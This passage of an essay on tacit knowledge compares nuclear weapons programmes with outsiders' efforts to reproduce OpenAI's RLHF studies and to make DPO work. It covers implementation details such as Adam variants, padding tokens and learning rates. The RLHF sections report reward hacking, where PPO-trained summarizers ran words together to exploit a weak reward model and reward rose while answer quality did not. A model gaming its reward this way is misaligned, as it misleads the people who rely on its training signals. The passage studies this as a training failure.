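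MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that the British found they could not duplicate the American bomb seems too strong. The British changed the design in 1950 because of a new requirement, rather than a failure to copy. They wanted the aircraft's crew to finish assembling the bomb in flight, for safety, and then worried about an accident during assembly. They also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results had stayed at Los Alamos, but written records could have supplied those. Still, many practical problems remained that the veterans could not solve, even with the manual.

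Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, could draw on the national stock of plutonium and enriched uranium, and its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. But few of them had designed a weapon before, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore opened in September 1952, and its first two tests, in March and April 1953, failed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) quotes the deputy test director's report that the tower holding the first device was "only one-third vaporized and more than half of it remained standing." Livermore's first successful test was in March 1955.

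Dennis cites these failures as proof that even well-trained people with full access to secret records can struggle to make a weapon. But Livermore had deliberately chosen new materials and methods that the records only partly covered, rather than copying Los Alamos. The overseas programmes, which were mostly more cautious, all seem to have succeeded with their first test, and MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view. Livermore's case shows how inexperience can hinder people who go beyond the existing record.

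Pakistan may have had the most complete help of all. American officials said that China had given it the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that the Pakistanis still took several years to master the design. Dennis cites press reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982, and judges that the gift did little to speed up the programme. If the reports are true, lack of material cannot explain the delay, whereas it might in the Soviet case. But the evidence consists of officials' remarks and newspaper stories about a secret programme, and outsiders cannot say with confidence when Pakistan's bomb was ready.

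The better-documented programmes compare as follows.

| Programme | Start to first successful test | Written help from an earlier programme | Help from people who had worked on one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | Fuchs's diagram and description | None |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | A manual written from memory | More than twenty Los Alamos veterans |
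| Livermore | 1952–1955 | All of Los Alamos's records | A few staff members |
| France | 1955–1960 | None known | None with experience of weapon design |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Some data that Soviet advisers left behind | Two Soviet designers, who told them almost nothing |

France had neither a design nor designers, yet it took as long to build an atomic bomb as Britain, which had both. Every later country took longer than the United States had, although each knew from the start that a bomb was possible. These times can't show which kind of help was worth more, because the countries differed too much in money, urgency and supply of material. But they make it hard to believe that a detailed drawing is most of the work of building a bomb. By contrast, three of the four countries that developed a hydrogen bomb after the United States moved from atomic to hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans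 had, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter most for the first step.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore later ran an experiment that seems to point the other way. In 1964 it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. The laboratory wanted to know what the "Nth country", whichever state might seek the bomb next, could do with limited means. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, from which government reviewers cut most of the technical content.

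The rules required a "credible" design that would produce a militarily significant explosion. The physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could reveal an answer through a facial expression. They chose the harder of the two wartime approaches, partly because it was more interesting. The work took about three person-years, and the finished design went through a hypothetical test in April 1967.

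Whether the weapon would have worked is less clear. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, points out that only its designers endorse the weapon in the uncensored parts of the main report. Two Livermore reviewers wrote that confidence in the expected size of the explosion seemed unwarranted, and some of the physicists' figures differed from those of the laboratory's secret programs. The best evidence of success was Dobson's memory, decades later, that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, had said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein suspected a few kilotons at most, but called this a hunch.

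Records that the National Security Archive has since published make it more likely that the design would have worked. A State Department official called the design workable when announcing a briefing on it. Frank told his audiences that only two facts about the experiment were not secret, and that one of them was its success. Neither man gave a figure for the yield, but it seems reasonable to think that the design would have produced a nuclear explosion of some size.

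Frank, however, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had help from anonymous bomb designers. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they could describe an experiment in writing, and the designers would calculate the result and send it back. A country developing a real bomb would have to build the apparatus itself, get it working and notice when it had gone wrong. The laser builders who had only the journals failed at this sort of work.

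The experimenters also did not manufacture anything. They assumed that the Nth country would have laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. An appendix to their report put the cost of the reactor and processing plants for the plutonium at about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run them.

Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was access to plutonium and uranium, not scientific know-how. That may be true of designing a bomb on paper, but the experiment could not show that it is true of building one. Frank told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi knew that undergraduates had produced similar paper designs, but did not see these as a problem for their claim, which was mainly about turning a design into a working weapon. The two findings are compatible.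 Good physicists can produce at least a first design from reading, without the original designers, but nobody has shown that reading can substitute for the skill of engineers and machinists.

### Forgetting and relearning

MacKenzie and Spinardi also thought that the nuclear powers might lose knowledge by accident if they stopped testing and their experienced designers retired. A partial precedent was the three-year suspension of US tests that began in 1958, during which designers came to trust their computer programs more. A test after the suspension showed that they had severely underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons, so designers can evidently lose some of their judgement without noticing.

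The United States later forgot how to make a classified warhead material code-named Fogbank. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes government auditors, who found that the nuclear agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the staff with the relevant expertise had retired or left. The agency had to pause a warhead refurbishment while experts searched old records and worked out the process again. In a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency said that any new production line for a complex material runs into such difficulties, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

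Fogbank supports a more modest version of the uninvention thesis. A rich state with the rest of its weapons industry intact lost one process and recovered it after a delay. Poor records were partly to blame, so better ones could have preserved some of what was lost. By contrast, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that detailed documents from a closed factory in Colorado now help it to make plutonium cores for warheads. It has also built an AI tool that searches more than two million classified documents, most of them written by people who are no longer there. The laboratory still relies on mentors for lessons "that can't be found in manuals or databases".

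MacKenzie and Spinardi limited their own thesis too. People who wanted to rebuild the bomb would know that it was possible, and that knowledge alone would keep them from giving up after early failures. They could also borrow skills from the nuclear power industry and from experts in conventional explosives. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their remaining claim is that a return to nuclear weapons after disarmament would be slow. They compared the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a machine and may make it more stable.

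### Slower, costlier and more likely to fail

Dennis draws much the same lesson for governments that want to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but lacking that knowledge is unlikely to stop it. The evidence supports this fairly well for states with money, trained scientists and the will to continue.

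Iraq comes closest to an exception. From about the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the literature thoroughly, and bought advanced equipment and useful computer programs from abroad. It still had no bomb in 1991, and a shortage of skilled people had held back its uranium production and weapon design. But Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, and inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War, so nobody knows whether it would have succeeded with more time. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

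States that succeed usually acquire the missing skills by training their own people. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that they often send scientists to foreign nuclear laboratories, officially for peaceful research, and then bring them home. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Successful states almost never recruit foreigners for important work. Western governments spent years trying to keep unemployed Soviet weapons scientists from leaving for hostile states, but gave much less attention to the Iranians who were going to Russia to learn.

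Trial and error can also replace a teacher. Iran had the materials and plenty of written information for its centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, but many of them broke apart. Its engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat and skin were enough to unbalance the machines. This knowledge fits in one sentence, but Carrigan estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably weeks of work before discovering it.

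A delay helps other governments only if they notice the programme and act in time, which they often can. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out that even South Africa's relatively small, secret effort was well known to American intelligence.

### Where the comparison with software fails

Producing the scarce material for a nuclear weapon usually takes far more money and labour than designing the weapon. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. A government can therefore slow a nuclear programme by controlling uranium, plutonium and the equipment that produces them, even if the designs leak. Someone who wants to alter an open-weight model needs computers, but can download the most expensive part, the trained model.

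Nuclear tests are also few, costly and hard to hide. The explosion destroys nearby instruments almost at once, which limits what designers can learn from each test. Someone who fine-tunes a small model can often try a setting in private, measure the result the same day and try again. Trial and error is therefore a much more practical substitute for a teacher in software than in weapons design.

The greatest difference is that a model file can be copied exactly, whereas workers have to make each bomb. One weapons expert cited by MacKenzie and Spinardi said that "documentation has never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication", even in the factories that produced the originals. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 queries a month per weapon system about nicked or scratched parts, and had to judge whether the damage mattered.

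## Reproducing OpenAI's reinforcement learning from human feedback

OpenAI published two early studies of RLHF for language models, one in 2019 and one in 2020, and released code for both. For the 2020 study it also released the human preference data and a trained model. Even an exact copy of a program may not run on someone else's machine, but the laser builders had far less to work from, so documents should have a better chance here of replacing contact with the people who did the work. Outsiders reproduced most of the results, but only in 2023 and 2024, and they had to work out many details that the papers left out.

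### Code that ran on one kind of machine

In the 2019 study, OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early language models, to continue text in a positive or descriptive style. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and training software, published *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which describes how a team rewrote the study's program in PyTorch, the toolkit that most researchers now use. The team wanted the new program to produce the same learning curves as the old one, so they first had to get the old one running.

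OpenAI's files no longer included all of the training text, so the team substituted similar public collections and could not say whether this affected the results. The program split its work among eight graphics processors (GPUs) and ran out of memory on a single one. It also depended on an old version of TensorFlow, Google's toolkit, which did not work on the newer A100 processors. Eight of the older V100s with 16 gigabytes of memory each did not have enough memory. The program worked only on eight V100s with 32 gigabytes each, which only Amazon rented out, for about $31 an hour.

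Nobody had withheld anything. Code contains more detail than a paper, but it goes out of date faster because it depends on software and hardware that keep changing.

The new program also behaved differently from the old one when the settings were the same. The team traced this to Adam, the standard rule for turning gradients into changes in a model's weights. Leaving aside a correction for the first few steps, Adam changes each weight by

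α m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a small number that prevents division by almost nothing. The 2014 paper that introduced Adam gives the rule in two slightly different forms. TensorFlow's programmers used the form in which ε stays fixed. PyTorch's programmers used the other, in which the corresponding term is ε√(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t counts the training steps and β₂ is usually 0.999. If a user sets ε to 0.00001 in both toolkits, PyTorch's term starts out about 30 times smaller and takes a few thousand steps to catch up. A smaller denominator means larger changes early in training, when the model is easiest to knock off course.

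To measure the effect, Hugging Face recorded the answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and trained on them with each version of Adam. After two epochs (passes over the data), the largest rise in a token's probability was to 1.23 times its original value with TensorFlow's Adam and 1.81 times with PyTorch's. PPO's safeguard against large steps also activated 4.4 times as often with PyTorch. A custom version of Adam that copied TensorFlow's arithmetic produced figures in line with TensorFlow's. The choice of Adam version made little difference to the smallest GPT-2 model but caused much larger swings in the biggest one, so someone who first tested the program on a small model would have found nothing wrong.

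After that fix, the new program's learning curves matched OpenAI's almost exactly on the two style tasks. The team did not reproduce the 2019 study's work on summarization. One run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at Amazon's price. The reward rose, but the model did not show the copying behaviour that OpenAI had reported.

### Summaries that improved with model size

Shengyi Huang, who led that project, then set out to reproduce OpenAI's 2020 study, which trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) explain in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that outsiders had struggled to reproduce OpenAI's later work on general chat models. Summaries are short, so training is faster, and a bad summary is fairly easy to recognize.

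Huang and colleagues used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds, which determine the random choices made during training, and included the failed runs in their analysis. They used one learning rate, 0.000003, for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate for each. They then used an OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, to judge whether each generated summary was better than one a person had written for the same post.

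Larger models did better at every stage, as OpenAI had found. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human ones nearly 80 per cent of the time, and both larger sizes beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. The PPO models wrote longer summaries than the models with supervised fine-tuning alone, which an AI judge may favour, but they also won when the team compared summaries of similar length. The main weakness is that the judge was a language model. Still, the results count against the idea that PPO works only for someone with a feel for its settings, since a single learning rate worked for three kinds of training and three sizes of model.

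Two runs of the smallest model earned a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. The models had learned to run words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Their KL divergence from the starting model was about 50 in one run and 85 in the other. At the team's setting of β = 0.05, the penalty took 2.5 and 4.25 points off their reward, which the reward model's scores more than offset.

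The reward model was probably part of the problem. The smallest one matched GPT-3.5's choice between two summaries only about 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The two larger ones matched it 73 and 77 per cent of the time. PPO ran as programmed in the failed runs, and no one has reported a mistake in the program.

### Four details and what they do

Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the datasets, models and training. Four of them show how differently a small choice can go wrong.

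GPUs process texts in batches of equal length, so the software fills up shorter texts with padding tokens and leaves these out of the loss. A separate end token marks where an answer stops. GPT-2 came without a padding token, and programmers commonly use the end token for both purposes. Code that leaves padding out of the loss then leaves out the real end tokens too, so the model never learns to stop and often keeps writing after finishing its summary. Adding a distinct padding token avoids this.

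Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. For each token in an answer, PPO computes the ratio between its probability under the current model and its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Before the first update these are the same model, so the ratio should be exactly 1. With dropout on, the two probabilities differ because they are calculated using different parts of the network. PPO then treats this random noise as a change in the model, and the noise also makes the KL penalty unreliable.

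The reward model learns to score an answer only at its end token, so its outputs at other positions are meaningless. If an answer is unfinished, the program can still read one of these outputs and train on it. To prevent this, OpenAI gave a fixed score of −1 to any answer that did not end properly, which also teaches the model to finish within the length limit. Huang's team could not find this step spelled out for the 2020 study, so they inferred it from the summaries written by OpenAI's released model. These always ended with an end token and stayed under 48 tokens, and a fixed penalty was the likely explanation.

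The last detail concerns the reward head, the extra layer that turns a language model's internal state into a single score. OpenAI's 2020 paper says its initial weights are drawn at random from N(0, 1/(d + 1)), where d is the width of the network. The code uses 1/√(d + 1) instead, and Huang and colleagues call the printed version a typo. For the smallest Pythia model, d is 2,048, which makes the two values about 0.0005 and 0.022. A reader who took the smaller one as the typical size of a weight would begin with scores about 45 times too small. All answers would get nearly the same score at first, and the rest of the network would get a much weaker signal. Huang's team reports no run with the wrong value, though, and training might well recover from it.

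The paper's formula may have been correct. Statisticians often put the variance second in this notation, and a variance of 1/(d + 1) is the same as a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1). If OpenAI's researchers meant the variance, a correct formula still misled experts who were reading closely, while the code was unambiguous on this point.

### Why the training curve does not help

The silent mistakes that Lambert describes leave the training curve looking normal, because training lowers whatever loss the code computes. They also tend to corrupt only part of the training signal. A model that never learns to stop can still learn to summarize, so its scores improve, but less than they should, and nobody can see the shortfall without a correct run for comparison.

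RLHF makes this worse because the reward model's score, which people naturally watch, also rises when the model being trained exploits the reward model's errors. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, saw this in a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. The loss stabilized and the reward climbed, but neither people nor GPT-4 found that the answers had improved to match. There were better warning signs in other measurements: the answers grew longer, the KL divergence changed sharply, and the model assigned unusually high probability to its own wording. Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model stopped after a fifth of its training was about as accurate as a fully trained one, yet gave poor results when they used it for PPO. Checking accuracy alone would therefore have given a trainer no reason to continue training the reward model.

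Packaged software can spread such a mistake to people who never see the code. In September 2024, a change to DeepSpeed, a widely used library for training large models, introduced an error for users who kept part of the optimizer in ordinary memory to save space on the GPU. Instead of adding up the gradients from several small batches before each step, the library passed on only those from the first. Other libraries built on DeepSpeed had the same fault. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found it more than a year later by running the same training in a library that did not use DeepSpeed. Fixing this and a smaller error in averaging raised one model's average test score from 48.3 to 54.0.

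The faulty code had weakened the supervised models used for comparison in many of the papers that proposed blending supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. These papers had reported that blending beat the ordinary practice of doing one after the other. With the code repaired, the ordinary practice beat every published alternative that Limozin and colleagues tested on mathematics. Earlier researchers had also reported that one Llama model could not follow a long system prompt, and had shortened the prompt for it. After correct training, the model followed the full prompt without difficulty, so they had apparently mistaken a software fault for a limit of the model.

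### Where the missing knowledge was

OpenAI had released its code, so little of what the two reproductions had to recover was hidden. The 2019 paper even mentioned that OpenAI used no dropout when training the model with PPO, and that text without a full stop in the right range got a fixed reward of −1. A quick reader could still miss the remark about dropout, because it doesn't mention that PPO's ratios depend on it.

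Other details were apparently recorded only in code. For example, OpenAI's program used a separate padding token and divided the model's raw outputs by the sampling temperature, a number that controls how varied the answers are, before computing probabilities. When Hugging Face left out this division in an informal test, the KL divergence rose faster than expected and performance fell. Even with the code, Huang's team had to make what they called an "educated guess" about how OpenAI got a million training episodes from only 116,722 posts. They assumed it had gone through the posts repeatedly in shuffled order.

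The difference between TensorFlow's and PyTorch's versions of Adam is the best example of a detail nobody had noticed. OpenAI's researchers had no reason to describe TensorFlow's version, because the question arose only when someone moved the program to PyTorch. The length of the wire in the TEA laser had gone unnoticed in a similar way. Once somebody had traced the problem to Adam, the difference took a few lines to describe. Every other detail on the lists can also be written down in a few lines, so all of them are relational knowledge in Collins's sense.

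The comparison with the laser is otherwise encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from documents. The successful laser builders all had personal help, whereas neither reproduction acknowledges any from people at OpenAI. But the Hugging Face team could run the original program, record the numbers at each stage and compare them with its own until they matched, which was almost as good as a visit.

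The reproducers had more expertise than most readers, however. Huang had already published a list of 37 implementation details of PPO in 2022. The gap of about four years between each study and its reproduction probably overstates the difficulty, since RLHF attracted far more interest after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Working time would be a better measure, but neither team reports it.

### What the checklists achieved

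Researchers had learned some years earlier that PPO owed much of its success to details outside the algorithm. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared PPO with the older trust region policy optimization (TRPO) on simulated walking robots. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper barely mentioned or omitted, such as rescaling the rewards and limiting the size of gradients. They tested both algorithms with and without such additions. The average scores on one robot were as follows:

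| Algorithm | Without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,043 | 2,466 |
| PPO | 2,142 | 2,513 |

The additions raised the scores by 17 to 21 per cent, while switching from TRPO to PPO raised them by 5 per cent at most. On another robot, TRPO beat PPO when both had the additions. A reader who implemented the PPO paper faithfully would have missed most of the benefit. Engstrom and colleagues also thank a colleague for finding a bug in their first version of both algorithms.

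Checklists made it possible to look up this sort of knowledge. Ben Bales described Huang's earlier list in *Details of implementation of machine learning algorithms* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, and one reader asked whether a detail that matters shouldn't be part of the algorithm. Teaching has moved toward covering such details. Lambert's course includes the common silent mistakes, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) has a whole part on implementation, evaluation and typical failures.

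Libraries go further, because their users don't need to know that a detail exists. Lambert recommends Hugging Face's TRL to beginners and the Allen Institute's Open Instruct for research. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced seven open libraries and found that they typically added the methods they adopted about 30 days after the paper appeared. Users could then often switch a method on by changing a setting. But the libraries had adopted only 37 of 1,598 general training methods published between January 2025 and June 2026. The papers behind the adopted methods were no more likely to have published code than the others, with 44 per cent of each group having done so.

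Companies still keep some of their practice private. Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. Seven had been trained on the developer's in-house system, and OpenAI's report on its gpt-oss model gave no detail about the methods that Pan looked for. Outsiders have the weights of these models but cannot run the original training program. Hugging Face was able to find the difference in Adam because it could run the original program.

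Using a library also means accepting other people's choices. *Rollout Cards* (2026) points out that TRL offers five incompatible variants of GRPO, a popular relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. Two papers that both report training "with GRPO" may therefore have done different things. Implementations often differ in how they average the loss. If every answer counts equally, each token in a 5-token answer has twice the weight of a token in a 10-token answer, whereas if every token counts equally, long answers have more influence. Lambert explains that the first choice can discourage long answers and the second can encourage wordy ones, so the user has to decide which would do more harm.

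A checklist does not settle such questions, because a detail that helps in one setting may do nothing in another. Rescaling the rewards was among the additions that mattered for the simulated robots, but Zheng and colleagues found it made no real difference to their language model. A related adjustment made Huang's models write shorter summaries, which GPT-3.5 rated lower, although the gap disappeared when summaries of equal length were compared. Whether to use this adjustment depends on whether the trainer wants short summaries.

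Trainers also have to judge whether a run is going well. Lambert treats a KL divergence that climbs gradually to between 2 and 5 as healthy and one above 10 as a warning, a rule that would have flagged both failed summarization runs. He calls these figures illustrative, because the right values vary with the model, the task and the algorithm. When something goes wrong, trainers often find little help in the public record. Among 7,075 discussions in the seven libraries, Pan found only 48 in which a user reported a training failure, and in 23 of those the user could not name a cause.

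Verma (2026) tries to fill this gap with *What Broke & Why*, a book organized around failed runs on one or a few GPUs. The runs use rewards that a program can check instead of human preferences, but the failures are familiar. In one, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another case, a ranking based on 36 test examples changed when Verma used 500. Verma had read the relevant papers and thought they were correct, but found no guidance in them on what to do first when a run was failing. The book therefore includes a chart that leads from each symptom to a first check. Lambert also advises trainers to read samples of what the model writes, which would have quickly exposed the summaries without spaces.

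## Direct preference optimization: a short formula that took months to work

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no reward model to initialize and no PPO run to watch, only preference pairs and a loss that takes a few lines of code. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) gave the derivation, the code for the loss and the main settings. Although DPO should therefore be about the easiest training method to learn from a document, the first strong open models to use it appeared only that autumn, and a team that used it in 2025 still ran into problems that researchers had hardly studied.

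### From the RLHF objective to a single loss

RLHF looks for the model whose answers have the highest average penalized reward:

r(x, y) − β ln [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here π is again the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. PPO moves towards the best model by trying out answers, whereas Rafailov and colleagues began with a known formula for that model. Lambert splits their derivation into four steps in *Lecture 6* of his course.

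Step 1 is the optimal model, which gives each answer the probability

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of those products over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other model does better, we can divide the RLHF expression by −β, which turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The result equals ln [π(y | x) / π*(y | x)] − ln Z(x). Averaged over the model's own answers, the first term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so the average of the whole expression is lowest when π and π* are identical.

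Suppose a model can give only two answers. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their rewards are 0 and 0.2, and β is 0.1. The factors are e⁰ = 1 and e² ≈ 7.39, so the products are 0.9 and 0.739, which add up to a Z of about 1.64. Dividing each product by Z gives the optimal model's probabilities, about 0.55 and 0.45. A real model can write so many answers that calculating Z would take too much computation, which had made the formula hard to use.

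Step 2 solves the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β ln Z(x)

Step 3 puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same term, β ln Z(x), which cancels. In the example, the logarithms of the two probability ratios are −0.49 and 1.51. They differ by 2.0, so with β = 0.1 the rewards differ by 0.2.

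Step 4 replaces the unknown optimal model with the model in training, and adjusts its weights to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. With c for the chosen answer and d for the rejected one, the loss is

L = −ln σ( β ln [ π(c | x) / π₀(c | x) ] − β ln [ π(d | x) / π₀(d | x) ] )

This is the reward-model loss with β times a log-ratio in place of each score. A trainer needs only the pairs, the model and a frozen copy of the starting model. The Allen Institute for AI's program computes the copy's probabilities in advance and then removes the copy from memory, according to the institute's code documentation page *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*.

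### Why a falling loss can mislead

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected answer's by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, σ(0.5) is about 0.62, and the loss is about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 before training, when both log-ratios were 0, so the model seems to have learned something.

If the log-ratios are −8 and −13, the margin is again 0.5 and the loss 0.47, but the model has become about 3,000 times less likely to write the answer that the judge preferred. The loss fell only because the probability of the rejected answer fell by an even larger factor.

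The lost probability must go to other answers, and the pairs do not determine which. In the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert notes a suggestion that it goes to text unlike anything in the training data, but adds that the practical effect is not well understood. The lecture includes a real run on a small Olmo model from Ai2, in which the margin widened while the chosen answer's probability drifted down. Some decline is normal, and in *RLHF progress*, a late 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert told readers not to worry if the rewards fell during DPO training. It is easy to write down that a trainer should watch the chosen answer's probability as well as the loss, but harder to say how far that probability can safely fall.

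Small changes to the formula can also do great damage. The gradient of the DPO loss gives each pair a weight of σ(−margin), which is 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 but less than 0.01 at a margin of 5, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin barely affect it. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, which raised the probability of the preferred answer and lowered that of the rejected one. The resulting model, when asked to summarize Reddit posts, repeated the word "when" dozens of times.

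### The learning rate

Rafailov and colleagues had good results from the start. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, their DPO model's summaries beat human ones about 61 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for PPO, and they reported doing "virtually no tuning" of the settings. But their largest model had 6 billion parameters and their tasks were fairly narrow. In *Tülu 3*, a post about a later Ai2 model, Lambert recalls that DPO had produced no clearly important model by the autumn of 2023. He says the breakthroughs all depended on finding a lower learning rate.

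The first breakthrough came in October, when Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face made Zephyr by giving Mistral 7B, an open base model, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. Each training run took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. On MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 marks a model's answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, while Meta's Llama 2 Chat scored 6.86 with ten times as many parameters and a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr's score was probably inflated, because GPT-4 had also rated its training data. Tunstall and colleagues also found it much worse than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding.

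Zephyr's DPO stage used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lambert wrote that this was low enough to confuse many practitioners, whose usual default was 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 600 times higher. A fairer comparison is with Zephyr's own supervised training, which used a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 40 times higher.

However, a setting nearly identical to the one that later worked had been in print since May. In an appendix, Rafailov and colleagues gave their default learning rate as 1 × 10⁻⁶, twice Zephyr's. They also used batches of 64 pairs where Zephyr used 32, so the two rates are the same in proportion to batch size.

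This looks like a case of mismatched salience. The appendix lists the learning rate among other defaults, without warning that a much higher one might fail, and readers used to higher rates had little reason to keep it. Some went well above it. Lambert's *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, published in Interconnects, discusses an Nvidia experiment in which DPO did slightly worse than PPO, and notes that its learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶ was high compared with those in more successful work. When the developers of another model, Starling, first tried DPO, they saw no significant improvement, though their starting model had already received similar training. Lambert did not consider either result conclusive, but a reader who saw only such results could reasonably have decided that the method was weak, much as Collins's beginner decides that bicycles do not work.

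The low learning rate may not be the only reason Zephyr succeeded. Zephyr also had a good base model and new preference data, and Lambert attributed the success of Zephyr and its successor to data as well as to the exploration of settings. The comparison therefore can't show what the low rate would have done by itself in June.

It is also unclear exactly how the Hugging Face team settled on 5 × 10⁻⁷. Trial and error probably played a part, since the team could finish a run in an afternoon. But in *Zephyr*, the team also thanks Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov and Archit Sharma, the DPO paper's three lead authors, for sharing their insights. There is no record of what they discussed, but the first group to produce a widely admired model with DPO had talked to its inventors, just as the successful laser builders had talked to people who had a working laser.

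### How fast the setting spread

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, 2023) describes the Tülu 2 models, which Ai2 published on 17 November 2023, a few weeks after Zephyr appeared. The largest had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as Zephyr. Its model card on Hugging Face lists a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 32 and three passes over the data, all the same as Zephyr's. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, says the team copied the settings directly and its first 70-billion-parameter run succeeded, which had never happened to him before.

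The two teams used different base models, different data for the supervised stage and different programs for DPO, so the settings worked without the original code. They also worked on a model so large that a single run took several weeks, which would have made trial and error very slow. The field took about five months to get from the DPO paper to Zephyr, but the next team could skip most of the search by using a few published settings.

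Lambert also co-wrote the Zephyr paper, so Tülu 2 doesn't clearly show what a team can learn from a document alone. Given the length of the run, Ai2 must have started it very soon after Zephyr came out, or even before. Shengyi Huang, who led the RLHF reproductions, was another co-author of the Zephyr paper, so the Zephyr team had unusual experience too. DPO then spread well beyond this group. According to Lambert, the developers of Llama 3 Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B used it or a variant.

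The published recipe also contained mistakes. Hugging Face's *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* explain that another company, Argilla, later found a few thousand wrong preference labels in UltraFeedback. A bug in Hugging Face's training library had also ended the supervised stage early. After correcting for both, the team found better settings than the ones in its paper. The original settings were good enough to copy, but some suited a dataset and library with faults that nobody had noticed when the paper came out.

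### Learning from two weak models

Researchers then turned to the data. For Tülu 3, released in November 2024, Ai2 collected answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of 22 models, many of them much larger than the 8-billion-parameter model it wanted to improve. Scoring the answers with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. The recipe was based on the common belief that a model learns best from answers better than its own.

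Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested that belief with answers from two small Llama models. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model after supervised fine-tuning and measured the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Geng and Lambert's slides, *Research in the Wild* (2026), add the scores for supervised fine-tuning.

| Further training of the Tülu 3 model | GSM8K score (per cent) |
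|---|---|
| None | 76.0 |
| SFT on answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which scores 75.7 | 70.3 |
| SFT on answers from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which scores 44.4 | 46.4 |
| DPO, with the 3-billion model's answers chosen over the 1-billion model's | 81.5 |

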